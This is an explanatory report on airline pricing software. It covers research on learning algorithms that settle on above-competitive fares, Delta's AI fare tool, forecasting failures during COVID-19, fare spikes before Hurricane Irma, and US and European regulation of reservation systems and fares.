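### Managers or software?

None of these studies can separate the effect of software from the effect of managers. Ciliberto and Williams used fares from a 10 per cent sample of tickets, averaged over each quarter. That average can rise because staff filed higher fares, because software closed the cheap classes earlier, or because more people booked late. The seat data are clearer, since managers decide how much capacity to schedule, but the data don't show how each airline's software responded.

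Any deliberate restraint in these periods more likely came from managers than from software. Standard revenue management systems had no model of competitors, so they could not have accounted for the risk that a fare cut in one city would bring retaliation in another. Automatic matching tools could have carried out the retaliation, but they would have been following rules written by people.

An airline's internal records could answer the question more directly if they included every fare filed, the forecasts, the seat limits the system recommended, and each change an analyst made. If managers were responsible, routes with more contact would have higher filed fares or fewer discounts, while the seat limits would still fit the forecasts. If the software were responsible, filed fares would be similar everywhere, but cheap classes on routes with more contact would close sooner than the airline's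 own demand and remaining seats justified.

Even these records might not separate the two completely, because systems learn from what managers have done. If Northwest's analysts never offered discounts in a rival's market, the airline's records would contain no evidence of what a discount there would earn. A system trained on those records could keep fares high even after everyone had forgotten the memo. To detect this, an airline would have to try lower fares on some randomly chosen routes among them and risk the retaliation that the memo warned about.

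## Can learning systems come to coordinate on their own?

Standard revenue management software can't keep a fare high to avoid retaliation by rivals unless somebody programs it to. A learning agent, a program that changes its pricing strategy in response to the rewards it receives, might learn to do this by trial and error. In simulations, pairs of these programs have often reached prices above the competitive equilibrium, with no instruction to cooperate and no contact except through their prices. Much less is publicly known about the learning systems that airlines have begun to use.

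### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Most of this research follows an experiment that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Programs set prices for competing products over and over, with no final round. Each program saw the prices from the previous round and pursued only its own profit. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates, one for the long-run reward of each possible action in each possible situation. After every round, the program corrects one entry:

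new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + discount × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

In the earlier example, two airlines can each charge $200 or $300 every week. Suppose both charged $300 last week, and the entry in airline A's table for charging $300 again is $400,000. Both charge $300 again, and A earns $24,000. If the program counts each dollar earned next week as 95 cents earned this week, and $400,000 is also its highest estimate for the situation it now faces, the new evidence puts the value at $24,000 + 0.95 × $400,000 = $404,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry rises by a tenth of the difference, to $400,400.

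If B keeps charging $300, this entry rises towards $480,000. The value of cutting to $200 depends on how B reacts. If B responded by charging $200 permanently, the cut would be worth about $370,000, and A's program would keep its current fare. If B never reacted, undercutting every week would be worth $560,000. So A's program can end up charging high fares without anyone telling it to, provided B's behaviour makes cutting less profitable than holding. But B's program is learning too, so the right values keep changing, and no general theorem guarantees where the two will settle.

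Calvano and colleagues found that their programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other cut too, and after a short price war both returned to high prices.

Their method doesn't extend easily to airlines. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) points out that with two sellers and 15 possible prices, each table already has 3,375 entries. If the programs remembered two rounds instead of one, each table would need more than 750,000. An airline also has to track its remaining seats, and it stops selling when the aircraft leaves.

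### A market with a departure date

Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, built a game with both features. Two identical airlines each have one flight between the same cities on the same day. They sell seats over 20 periods. In each period, the airlines simultaneously choose their own fares from 15 options, after seeing the previous period's fares, the seats left on both flights and the time remaining.

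A thousand potential customers appear in every period. With the paper's prices multiplied by 100 to make dollars, the share who choose airline A is

A's share = a / (a + b + 1)

where a = exp[(200 − A's fare) / 25], b is the same expression with B's fare, and the 1 stands for people who stay at home. If both airlines charge $192.50, each gets 36 per cent of the customers. If A cuts its fare to $169.30, its share rises to 59 per cent and B's drops to 23 per cent.

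Carrying a passenger costs an airline $100, and each airline has 8,800 seats, or 440 per period. No aircraft is that large, but only the ratio of seats to customers matters here. Friedrich and colleagues calculated what the airlines would charge in a competitive equilibrium and what a single owner of both flights would charge.

| | Fare | Seats each airline sells per period | Profit per airline per period |
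|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | $169.30 | 440 | $30,500 |
| Single owner | $192.50 | 365 | $33,800 |

The two profits are only about 11 per cent apart, because scarce seats already keep competitive fares high. An airline that will fill its aircraft anyway gains little by undercutting. With unlimited seats, the competitive fare would be $147. Airlines colluding perfectly in this market would fly with 17 per cent of their seats empty.

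The paper's collusion index measures where the airlines end up between the two benchmarks. Each airline's gain, g, is

g = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (single-owner profit − competitive profit)

averaged over the 20 periods. The index then combines the two gains:

collusion index = [(√g₁ + √g₂) / 2]²

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Its square roots lower the value when only one airline benefits. Profit gains of 0.1 and 0.1 give an index of 0.1, while gains of 0 and 0.2 give 0.05. Because the index depends only on profits, a high value could mean either that the programs are deterring each other from cutting fares or that they are overcharging by mistake, which can happen when each airline ignores the other's fare.

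### Why collusion should unravel

In theory, a departure date makes collusion impossible. Suppose both airlines have charged $192.50 up to period 20, the last before departure. If one now cuts its price to $169.30, its profit for that period rises from $33,800 to about $41,000, and its rival has no time left to respond. Both airlines should therefore compete in period 20. In period 19, each can work out that both will compete in period 20 whatever happens now, so a cut in period 19 carries no penalty either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Limited seats complicate the argument, because the standard proof that the game has only one equilibrium no longer applies.

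Real airlines meet again on the next day's flight and can retaliate there for a fare cut. Friedrich and colleagues ruled this out by giving their programs no record of fares on earlier flights. A program could still use what it had learned from those flights, but it could not respond to a particular cut on one flight by cutting fares on the next.

The programs colluded anyway, probably because trial and error rarely uncovers every step of the reasoning. A program can easily discover that a price cut in period 20, the last, goes unpunished. But it has no reason to cut in period 19 until its rival has learned to compete in period 20 regardless, and no reason to cut in period 18 until both have learned to compete in period 19. The programs have to learn these steps in order, and they experiment less as training goes on. Consistent with this explanation, Friedrich and colleagues found more collusion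 when they divided the sale into more periods.

### What the programs learned

With so many seats, the game has more than 17 billion combinations of last fares and remaining seats, far too many for a table, so Friedrich and colleagues used two methods based on neural networks. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the long-run profit from each fare and normally picks the fare with the highest estimate. At first it chose every fare at random, and by the end of training it did so about 1.5 per cent of the time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns in small steps, raising the probability of choosing fares that earned more than expected. The researchers trained 100 pairs of programs with each method, for 50,000 flights with DQN and 1,000 with PPO.

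Both kinds of program competed at first and later colluded. Early in training, each faced a rival that chose fares mostly at random, and the best response was the competitive fare. As the random choices became rarer, the programs could adapt to each other, and their fares rose together.

In the last tenth of training, the collusion index averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN. Both figures are lower than in earlier experiments without departure dates or seat limits. If the two airlines gained equally, these figures imply that profits in this market were only about 5 per cent above the competitive level with PPO and 2.5 per cent with DQN. Collusion can therefore still occur when flights have a departure date.

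The two methods colluded in different ways. The DQN programs raised their fares gradually while a flight was on sale and cut them near departure, so they had learned the last steps of backward induction but not the rest. The PPO programs started with high fares, slowly undercut each other, and raised fares again at the end.

Friedrich and colleagues tested how the programs dealt with a price cut by forcing one of them to lower its fare in the first or the ninth period. With DQN, the rival lowered its own fare a little, and both soon returned to their previous pricing. Over the whole flight, the program that made the cut neither gained nor lost profit from it, and its rival lost 0.2 per cent of its profit. When the DQN programs responded to a cut in the middle of the sale, they undercut the rival slightly, but near departure they cut much further.

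This is some evidence of punishment, but a penalty that leaves the offender no worse off is a weak deterrent. The forced cut also lasted only one period, so the test doesn't show what an airline could earn by undercutting a colluding program from start to finish. PPO programs punished even less, although they had the higher index, so their high prices may not depend on threats. Friedrich and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which prices stay near the monopoly level when one seller uses a common type of learning algorithm and the other follows a pricing plan that ignores its rival's actions.

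### Which conditions bring competition back

Hiding information from the programs made little difference. This matters because real airlines can't see each other's remaining seats, at least not directly.

| Change to the experiment | Index with PPO | Index with DQN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Programs can't see the rival's remaining seats | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Programs can't see the time left | 0.36 | 0.19 |
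| One airline has 9 per cent fewer seats | 0.44 | – |

Some changes in training had much larger effects. Developers often speed up PPO by having it learn from many simulated copies of a game at once. When Friedrich and colleagues did this, the programs reached the competitive level quickly and stayed there, probably because each batch of data contained so many versions of the rival's behaviour that a program could not adapt to any one of them. Programs with a low learning rate also competed more, since they adapted too slowly to establish a joint rise in fares.

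Scarcer seats made the programs more competitive too, but scarcity also raises the competitive fare. At 365 seats per period, the competitive fare equals the single owner's fare of $192.50, so travellers pay that much even without collusion.

### From simulated flights to real ones

The DQN programs needed 50,000 flights to learn, or 137 years on a route with one flight a day. PPO needed less than three years, but three years of poor fares would still be expensive. Grondin and colleagues measured the effect of slow learning by training Q-learning programs on the prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the $200 and $300 fare table. The programs learned to cooperate, but those that found the ideal strategy took so long that a program that had learned faster, without settling on one strategy, was still about 17 per cent ahead in total reward after a million rounds.

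An airline could shorten the process by learning from hundreds of flights at once, but that might prevent collusion if it has the same effect as training PPO on many copies of the game. It could also train its program in a simulator first, but the program would then have practised against the wrong rival. Friedrich and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn in which colluding programs went back to competing when they met unfamiliar opponents, then resumed colluding as they continued to learn. Airlines face the same few rivals on a route for years, so unfamiliar opponents are less of an obstacle for them than for most sellers. Sellers built on language models may need less practice because they start with general knowledge about markets.

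The choice of settings is a more serious problem. Grondin and colleagues note that earlier researchers varied the learning rate and other settings but always gave every seller the same ones. When sellers had different settings, it became difficult for all of them to earn more than the competitive profit. Real airlines are unlikely to choose identical settings by chance. Friedrich and colleagues tested different learning rates, but they also gave both airlines the same method and settings, so their tests don't address this problem.

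Grondin and colleagues restored the high prices by giving a program a second objective. Besides learning to price, it learned to model the other sellers and exploit regularities in their behaviour. They present this as evidence that slightly more complex algorithms can overcome the practical difficulties. But a developer who builds a program to exploit rivals' reactions has partly chosen the result, so this is weaker evidence that programs would come to collude on their own.

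Demand in the airline game is also much simpler than in reality. The same number of customers arrives in every period, their sensitivity to price never changes, and a given pair of fares always produces the same sales. At the large US airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, a flight sold nothing on 89 per cent of days. Such sparse sales would make it much harder for a program to learn whether a high fare had made more money. The game also leaves out late business travellers, connecting passengers, cancellations and overbooking. It has only two airlines, and other experiments that Friedrich and colleagues cite found less collusion with more sellers, though it didn't disappear.

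### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad and colleagues compared stations before and after they adopted it. Lacking a list of adopters, the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices.

Friedrich and colleagues put the resulting increase in retailers' margins at 38 per cent. A margin is what the station keeps after paying for the fuel, so the percentage effect on the pump price is much smaller. A station that kept 8 cents a litre before would now keep about 11. The figure is unlikely to describe the average German station, because Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them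 adopted the software.

Grondin and colleagues object that studies of this kind can't separate collusion from better pricing, since a company may improve its demand estimates when it installs a learning program. The pattern across stations answers part of this objection. Better estimates should also have helped a station with no competitors, but its margin did not rise, so the software probably weakened competition. It is harder to say how, because the programs may have learned to respond to each other's price cuts or may have estimated demand without accounting for each other. Petrol stations also never sell out and have no departure date, so the 38 per cent figure can't be applied to airlines.

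### What Delta has deployed

Among airlines, Delta has said the most about its use of AI in pricing. At an investor event in November 2024, its president, Glen Hauenstein, described a plan to merge the department that sets the fare ladder with the one that decides which fares to keep on sale. A single system would produce one price for each request, according to Leff. Combining the departments would remove the split that caused many of the pricing errors in the study by Hortaçsu and colleagues. In that study, a better-coordinated airline earned more and travellers lost out.

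Delta's software comes from Fetcherr, an Israeli company. Travel Weekly's *Delta's use of AI airfare tool sparks scrutiny on pricing* reports that on 10 July 2025 Hauenstein said Delta was using it on 3 per cent of its domestic network and aimed to reach 20 per cent by the end of that year. Ivanova (2025), in *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI*, reports that the 3 per cent was triple the share nine months earlier, which would have been about 1 per cent.

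It isn't entirely clear what these percentages measure. Travel Weekly refers to a share of the network and Ivanova to a share of fares, while Leff describes Fetcherr's system as controlling a small part of Delta's domestic seat inventory. Three per cent of routes could bring in much more or much less than 3 per cent of revenue.

Delta has also described the software's role differently to investors and politicians. Hauenstein told investors it was like "a super analyst" that works around the clock. In its letter to the three senators, Delta called it a decision-support tool whose recommendations analysts "oversee and fine-tune". The company had reason to stress the software's power to investors and its limits to politicians. Both descriptions could be true, since analysts can set limits and check unusual cases while the software handles the rest. Analysts are unlikely to examine every price,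 because in the letter Delta cited the tens of millions of fares on sale at any time as a reason for using AI.

The letter lists competitors' offers among the influences on Delta's prices but does not specify how Fetcherr's software uses them, which makes it hard to apply the experiments to Delta. A system can forecast demand, recommend a fare and retrain on new sales without testing how a rival responds. According to Constellation Research's *Delta starting to scale its AI-driven dynamic pricing system* (2025), Hauenstein said that the models needed training and that the project was "still in the test phase". Neither remark shows whether the software learns by trial and error, as DQN and PPO do.

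Ivanova quotes Hauenstein as calling the early effect on unit revenue "amazingly favorable". Unit revenue is what an airline earns for each seat it flies a given distance. Better forecasts, higher fares for late customers or weaker competition can all raise it, so the remark is no more evidence of coordination than of good forecasting.

### One vendor, several airlines

Fetcherr's other clients in July 2025 included Azul, WestJet, Virgin Atlantic and VivaAerobus, according to Ivanova. A vendor that serves competing airlines could bring their prices closer together in several ways, even if the airlines don't communicate with each other.

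The most direct way to coordinate fares would be for a pricing vendor to pool its clients' private data. A system with access to one airline's bookings and remaining seats could use them when recommending fares to a rival airline. Delta told the senators that it gives Fetcherr no personal information, but that assurance doesn't cover commercial data such as bookings.

Prices could also converge if the vendor kept each client's data separate but sold them all the same model. Grondin and colleagues suggest that a pretrained algorithm from a third party could give sellers matching settings they would be unlikely to choose independently. The model could also make their fares move together. In the earlier example of two airlines that each estimate demand without looking at the other's fare, fares settled higher when the airlines' past fares were more closely correlated. If half of the variation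 in each airline's fares comes from the shared model and the other half is independent, the correlation is 0.5, and fares can settle at $240 instead of the competitive $200.

The vendor's interests could also matter. If those two airlines were stuck at $300 and only one was a client, the vendor could raise that client's revenue by recommending a lower fare. If both were clients, moving them both to the competitive fare would cut their combined revenue. A vendor paid a percentage of its clients' revenue would therefore earn more by leaving both fares at $300. This incentive is hypothetical, and Fetcherr may not charge that way.

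None of these mechanisms is likely to have had much effect on Delta's domestic fares in 2025. The four other clients that Ivanova names are all foreign airlines, which US law bars from carrying passengers between two American cities, so Delta's software was not competing against any of them on domestic routes. The mechanisms could have had more effect on international routes, where Delta's letter also mentions test markets. But Virgin Atlantic is a poor test case because Delta owns part of it, and US regulators have allowed the two to coordinate their transatlantic fares.

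The public accounts of Delta's project cover its revenue, its plans and its use of personal data. They don't compare fares at airlines that use the vendor, Fetcherr, with fares at airlines that don't, so they offer no evidence either way on whether Fetcherr has aligned its clients' prices. Constantin, relaying a Bloomberg report from July 2026, describes AI pricing as raising fares on busy routes and sometimes lowering them on quiet ones. An airline with better forecasts would do the same even if it had no competitors.

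## What happens when demand suddenly stops resembling the past?

Airlines predict future bookings mainly from past ones. In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 cut worldwide demand for flights by 90 to 95 per cent, according to *Airline OR Innovations Soar During COVID-19 Recovery* (Garrow, Lurkin and Marla, 2022), a summary of four industry conferences. The old records then described customers who had stopped flying, and airlines had too few new bookings to forecast from instead.

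### When a booking stops meaning what it used to

Airlines interpret early bookings mainly with the booking curve, which shows how a flight's bookings normally build up before departure. If flights on a route usually have half their final bookings 30 days out, a flight with 30 bookings at that point should end up with 60.

INFORMS's *Airline response to COVID-19* (2021) reports that people were booking only about ten days ahead and that nearly all tickets had become refundable. If half of customers used to book at least 30 days out and only a tenth do now, a flight with six bookings at that point will end up with 60, but the old booking curve predicts 12. Free cancellation makes forecasts too high, because some early bookers are only holding a seat in case a border opens. When an airline cancels a flight and moves its passengers to the next one, bookings on the next flight jump without any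 new customers.

Airlines cancelled flights on a huge scale during the pandemic. Vinod's *Airline revenue planning and the COVID-19 pandemic* compares the December schedules of eight US airlines with the versions published in September. In 2019, the airlines kept 98 per cent of the planned capacity. In 2020, they still had 95 per cent of it on sale in October, but only 57 per cent in November.

No single correction could fix the forecasts, because demand fell unevenly. In November 2020, United's head of pricing, Dave Bartels, said that some markets and booking periods were close to normal while many others were down massively (Aviation Week, *Crisis Changes Airline Booking Trends; Pent-Up Demand Awaits Opportunities To Travel*). Each later wave of infections also affected bookings differently from the one before, according to *UP from the Abyss* (2022), a slide deck from United's revenue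 management staff.

### Cheap seats on empty aircraft

Even a correct forecast could have produced poor prices. Suppose the 100-seat flight with fares of $300 and $120 now expects only ten customers. Holding back a seat is worthless when 90 will fly empty, so the bid price drops to zero and the system opens every fare class. If all ten customers would have paid $300 but buy the $120 fare, the airline earns $1,200 instead of $3,000. *COVID Task Force 7*, from the revenue management software supplier PROS, acknowledges that excess capacity could in theory have this effect, and explains that conventional systems calculate the lowest fare an airline should accept but not the highest it could charge.

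A low fare can make sense if it persuades more people to fly. But in 2020 many people could not travel at any price, and the consulting firm BCG warned that cutting prices was fruitless when there was no demand to stimulate. It advised companies to set criteria for overriding their systems. It also warned that analysts tend to favour volume over price, so letting people decide would not necessarily help.

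United's slides summarise the early months as "Excess capacity – 'turn off' the forecasts". This was reasonable, since a system for rationing scarce seats is of little use on an empty aircraft.

### How fast should a forecast learn?

Forecasts mattered again once passengers started to return, but by then data from the slump could have made them too low. Suppose high-fare demand on the 100-seat flight returns to its old average of 40, but the system still forecasts ten. It holds back 12 seats for high-fare passengers instead of 42. If plenty of people want the $120 fare, the airline earns about $14,160 instead of $18,040, or 22 per cent less. As in a spiral-down, the error is hard to detect because the sales records leave out the high-fare passengers the airline turned away.

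PROS's *COVID Task Force 2* reports that the company's forecasting software normally took 8 to 16 weeks to adapt to new conditions. Airlines could make it learn faster, but it would then treat the low demand of spring 2020 as part of the normal seasonal pattern and forecast too little demand for the following spring. They could also make it learn more slowly, which works for a disruption of a few weeks but not for one of many months.

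PROS recommended that all its airline customers censor the lockdown period by setting the software to leave those weeks out of its stored summary of past seasons. (Here the airline discards data deliberately, unlike the censoring that happens when a fare class closes.) Airlines had to act quickly because the software updated its summary about once a week and did not keep all the raw data. An airline that acted too late had to rebuild the history of its most important routes or restart the whole forecaster. PROS still recommends censoring in *How Airlines Keep Demand Forecasts Accurate in Turbulent Times*, along with a modest manual increase to the forecast for the expected recovery.

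Airlines could still use some of what they had learned about demand before the pandemic. Garrow and colleagues describe work by Fiig and Wittman that separates the stable parts of demand from the volatile ones. Americans still wanted to travel at Thanksgiving, and demand still varied by month and day of the week much as it had before. The number of customers and the timing of their bookings had changed, so Fiig and Wittman estimated those from current searches.

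### What people did when the forecasts failed

Many airlines went back to forecasting demand by hand, according to INFORMS. Air Canada forecast its no-shows by hand and developed a test to decide when forecasts based on historical data were consistent and stable enough to use again. It planned to make the same decision about its demand forecasts one market at a time.

Air Canada also had a machine-learning model that compared its own forecasts with the existing system's and flagged the largest differences. Before the pandemic, this had improved accuracy by more than 25 per cent on average across 60 pairs of cities. During the pandemic, the airline added invented data representing different speeds of recovery. The model only made suggestions, and analysts decided whether to change the figures in the revenue management system. Several other airlines took the same approach. A Lufthansa manager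 said one reason was that the new data sources sometimes contradicted each other and "someone has to make up his mind".

These sources varied widely. Lufthansa used infection and vaccination figures, and Southwest counted people passing through airport security. Alaska found that searches for vaccine appointments predicted bookings a week ahead. Shopping data was the most common addition. Garrow and colleagues report that it cut the average error in market-size forecasts from 17.7 to 6.3 per cent in one test by the software company Sabre. The pandemic therefore gave airlines a good forecasting reason to want the kind of data at issue in the November 2026 lawsuits.

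Human intervention probably prevented a good deal of damage. Without it, systems would have kept applying booking curves that no longer held, or recorded the lockdown as an ordinary season. But these accounts come mostly from airline managers and software vendors, and they don't include the share of recommendations analysts rejected or how much revenue that saved.

Amadeus, which sells a new forecast-adjustment tool, reports that Scandinavian Airlines tested it on 92 routes and improved forecast accuracy by 30 per cent compared with before the pandemic. Vinod proposed monitoring current performance instead of relying on historical forecasts, but acknowledged that nobody had yet tried the method in practice. *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) calculates bid prices from past bookings without forecasting demand. This avoids reconstructing which fares were on sale at the time,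 but a sudden change in behaviour could still make the past bookings misleading.

### Shocks that only partly fade

After the attacks of September 2001, it would have been a mistake for airlines to delete the crisis weeks from their data and forecast from the older history, because part of the fall in demand lasted. In *Assessing the impact of the September 11 terrorist attacks*, Ito and Lee (2004) used monthly US data from 1986 to 2003 to separate the effect of the attacks from that of the recession that had already begun. They found a temporary fall in demand of more than 30 per cent and a further fall of about 7.4 per cent that had not faded by November 2003.

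An airline that treated the whole drop as temporary would have returned to forecasts about 8 per cent too high, while one that treated a 30 per cent drop as permanent would have forecast demand about a quarter too low. An average correction would not have suited every route either. Between the years ending June 2001 and June 2003, the number of passengers on trips under 250 miles fell by 26 per cent, much more than on long trips, partly because new security checks made driving more attractive. Ito and Lee studied demand, not software, so their results show how hard the forecasting problem was but not how airlines' systems handled it.

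In 2026 the shock came from costs, as fuel prices soared. *Airlines' new normal* (Bomey, 2026) describes how airlines responded by raising fares and cutting flights. By June fares were up about 20 per cent and demand had held. *Airfares Are Up 20%, Demand Is Strong. Even Airline CEOs Are Surprised* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, had "expected a bigger elasticity effect than we've seen so far" and still expected one.

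Experienced people can evidently misjudge an unfamiliar shock too. An airline's own estimate of price sensitivity may have been a poor guide in 2026, because it includes customers who switch to a rival when only one airline raises its fares, and rivals were raising theirs as well. The reports don't cover how well the airlines' software predicted demand.

### Why fares jumped before Hurricane Irma

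When demand surges suddenly, the displayed fare can rise several times over without anyone changing a filed price. United's slides include a simplified fare ladder with nine classes from $50 to $600, most of which require advance purchase. The table shows the lowest fare available when every class is open.

| Days before departure | Lowest fare |
|---|---|
| 21 or more | $50 |
| 14 to 20 | $200 |
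| 7 to 13 | $300 |
| Fewer than 7 | $500 |

Someone who decides on Tuesday to leave on Friday would pay $500 even if the aircraft were empty. As the aircraft fills, the system closes the $500 class too, leaving only the $600 fare. A hurricane raises fares in both ways, because everyone books late and wants the same few seats.

Hurricane Irma approached Florida in early September 2017, normally a quiet time for airlines. Two senators cited a Miami–Hartford fare that rose from $159 to $1,020 in a day. The report they quoted called the increase "nearly tenfold" (Roll Call (2017)), but it was a little over sixfold. Travellers posted screenshots of fares above $3,000. United told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that one of the most extreme, a $6,785 fare from Miami to Colorado, was for a first-class seat that had appeared as economy by mistake.

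Typical prices rose much less. Kayak, a travel search site, told Fortune (2017) that fares of around $350 the week before rose by 25 per cent at the peak, while searches for flights out of southern Florida rose by 388 per cent over four days. A few very high fares are compatible with this smaller typical rise. Seth Kaplan of the trade publication Airline Weekly said that most seats had sold quickly and fairly cheaply, leaving a few at "crazy prices". He thought the systems "did what they were supposed to do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some airlines cap one-way fares out of Florida* (2017).

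If Kaplan was right, the high fares came more from the objective the airlines had given their software than from a malfunction. The software sold scarce seats for as much as the fare ladder allowed, without accounting for evacuation or public anger.

### What the fare caps achieved

Managers then overrode the software. Delta said that on 5 September it began disabling the algorithm that raises prices as seats run out, and that from the next day it capped fares out of Florida and the Caribbean at $399. United also set a cap of $399. American and JetBlue capped direct flights at $99, and JetBlue capped connecting trips at $159 "up to the last available seat" (Fortune's *Hurricane Irma* (2017)). Delta probably needed the cap as well as the algorithm change, because on a fare ladder like United's, the advance-purchase rules would keep late fares high even with every class open.

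The caps saved money for anyone who got a ticket, but the capped seats sold out almost immediately. Kaplan compared getting one to winning the lottery. A cap gives scarce seats to the people who happen to look first instead of those who can pay the most, but it doesn't let more people leave.

Extra flights let more people leave. American added 16 flights from Miami on 7 September, with more than 3,600 seats, and Delta said it had added 13,000 seats in all. Both kinds of override helped, but only the extra flights addressed the shortage of seats, and changing the pricing software could not have added any.

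In September 2026 India's aviation minister refused to cap festive-season fares, citing higher fuel costs (Senjo M R, 2026, *Festive travel may cost more as govt rules out airfare cap*). New rules will allow temporary caps from 2027 in "extraordinary situations" but do not define the term (Gajara, 2026, *New Airfare Regulations*). The rules followed reports that festive fares had risen by more than 450 per cent. The missing definition could matter a great deal in a surge like Irma's, when most of the cheap seats had gone before the airlines acted.

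### What the inquiries found

The fullest official investigation of an emergency fare increase followed the derailment of an Amtrak train in Philadelphia on 12 May 2015, which stopped rail traffic on part of the busy line between Washington and Boston. Travellers complained about air fares, and in July the government asked Delta, American, United, Southwest and JetBlue for pricing data (U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT Requests Information on Airline Pricing Response to Amtrak Derailment* (2015)).

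Investigators examined over 5,000 pages of data on 62 routes. Blane Workie, the department's enforcement chief, wrote in the closing letter that fares had risen on many routes and fallen on some. The investigators found no unfair manipulation of fares or capacity, and no "unconscionable increases in fares beyond normal pricing levels", so the airlines had not broken the law against unfair practices.

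The investigators saw no sign of airlines going beyond their ordinary pricing to exploit the derailment, but travellers could still have paid more because of it. Last-minute fares are normally high, so an airline can charge stranded passengers several times the advance price and stay within its usual range.

The complaints about fares before Hurricane Irma had fewer consequences. According to Snopes (2017), Florida's law against price gouging did not cover air fares, so the state's attorney general could only ask airlines to comply voluntarily. The Department of Transportation told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would review the complaints for violations, but it does not appear to have published a result. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, cites a study of fare data that found prices before Irma responded to supply and demand much as they do before a major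 holiday.

### Did the systems fail together, or make each other worse?

There is strong evidence that individual airlines' forecasts failed in 2020. Managers at KLM, United and Air Canada described the problem, as did the companies that had sold airlines their software. Some of those companies were selling replacements, but the fall in demand was so large that their accounts are easy to believe.

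Many forecasts also failed at the same time, though it is much less clear that shared software was the reason. Travel Weekly's *Pandemic prompts airline revenue management shake-up* names PROS, Sabre, Amadeus and a subsidiary of Accelya as the dominant suppliers. Their systems shared a weakness because they all relied on booking history. But the lockdowns hit nearly every airline, and a system that an airline had built itself from past bookings would have failed too. None of these accounts measures the effect of sharing, which would require comparing forecast errors on similar routes between airlines with the same supplier and airlines with different ones.

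The repairs may have made airlines more alike than the original systems did. PROS gave all its airline customers the same basic advice about censoring, and later sent some of them specific settings. According to PROS's *COVID Task Force 5*, the company trained one model of the recovery on about 625 million bookings from roughly 20 of the world's biggest airlines. If that model had predicted the recovery too early, several airlines could have held back too many seats at once. There is no sign that this happened, but a shared model could cause a shared error more directly than four suppliers each using historical data could.

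There is no good evidence that the systems' interaction made any of these shocks worse, though it could have, since each airline's fares affect its rivals' bookings and therefore their forecasts. BCG warned of a "race to the bottom" during the pandemic, but that isn't evidence that one took place. Ito and Lee found that average fares and traffic both stayed below their expected levels for two years after September 2001, but weak demand alone could explain the lower fares. Better evidence would be fares that fell further on competitive routes than on monopoly routes with the same loss of demand, though even then managers, rather than the systems, might have made the cuts.

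This channel between airlines may be faster now. Skift (2020) reported that Alaska Airlines was adopting an Amadeus system that takes in the fares other airlines file through ATPCO. Its old system did not use those fares when controlling seats. An airline can use current fares to detect a change in the market before it shows up in its own bookings, but a rival's mistake can also enter its calculations before any customers switch airlines.

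## How have regulators dealt with automated fare-setting?

No US agency has controlled domestic air fares since the early 1980s. Regulators can still act against deception, unfair competition and agreements between rivals, but they have done more about the systems that display and distribute fares than about the software that sets them. Their most detailed rules covered the screens that travel agents used to look up flights.

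### When airlines owned the travel agent's screen

Before travellers could book online, travel agents found flights through computer reservation systems, and airlines owned the biggest ones. American ran SABRE and United ran Apollo, and both also listed other airlines' flights. An owner could put its own flights at the top of the list and charge rivals high fees to appear. A busy agent was likely to book from the first screen, so a rival with a cheaper or faster flight further down could lose the sale.

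Rival airlines could not easily leave Apollo. Frontier Airlines told Congress in 1984 that agents who used Apollo made 72 per cent of travel-agent bookings around Denver, Frontier's hub, according to *Reaching Colluding Altitude* (Modi, 2026), a law journal article about airline pricing software.

The Civil Aeronautics Board adopted rules for computer reservation systems in 1984, shortly before it closed. The rules barred the systems' owners from using an airline's identity, directly or indirectly, to rank flights, and from charging some airlines more than others to take part. The Board also feared that owners could see their rivals' confidential sales data, though American Airlines denied having better access than anybody else. United challenged the rules in a federal appeals court and lost in 1985.

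Airlines adapted to the ranking criteria that the rules still allowed. Reservation systems commonly listed a connection under one airline's code above a connection between two airlines. A large airline could therefore move its connections up the screen by putting its code on a regional partner's flights, without changing the flights. The rules also required equal fees but did not limit them, so an airline that owned a system could still charge every rival a high fee.

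The rules ended because the airlines sold their reservation systems. By 2004 no US airline owned one, and the Department of Transportation, which had inherited the rules, concluded that competition between the systems was no longer direct competition between airlines. In January 2004 it repealed most of the rules and kept the ban on biased displays for a final six months.

Europe kept its rules for reservation systems but loosened them. The European Community adopted a code of conduct in 1989, and the European Union replaced it in 2009 with one that gave reservation systems and airlines more freedom to negotiate fees. The new code still required a neutral main display, and airlines that owned part of a system had to give competing systems the same flight information as their own. At the time, Air France, Iberia and Lufthansa still held shares in Amadeus.

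Neither set of rules covered how an airline chose which fares to offer. By 1987, Ronnie Yoder, a judge at the Department of Transportation, had written that "yield management and secrecy combine" to make it very difficult for a traveller to find the cheapest ticket.

### Who can act on air fares now

Four kinds of authority could deal with pricing software in the United States, and each has a different limit.

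| Authority | What it can act against | Main limit on its power over fares |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Agreements that restrain trade | It has to prove an agreement |
| Department of Transportation | Unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition by airlines and ticket agents | Its power to make general rules is in dispute |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The same kinds of conduct in most other industries | The law exempts airlines |
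| States | Violations of their own consumer and antitrust laws | Federal law overrides state laws related to air fares |

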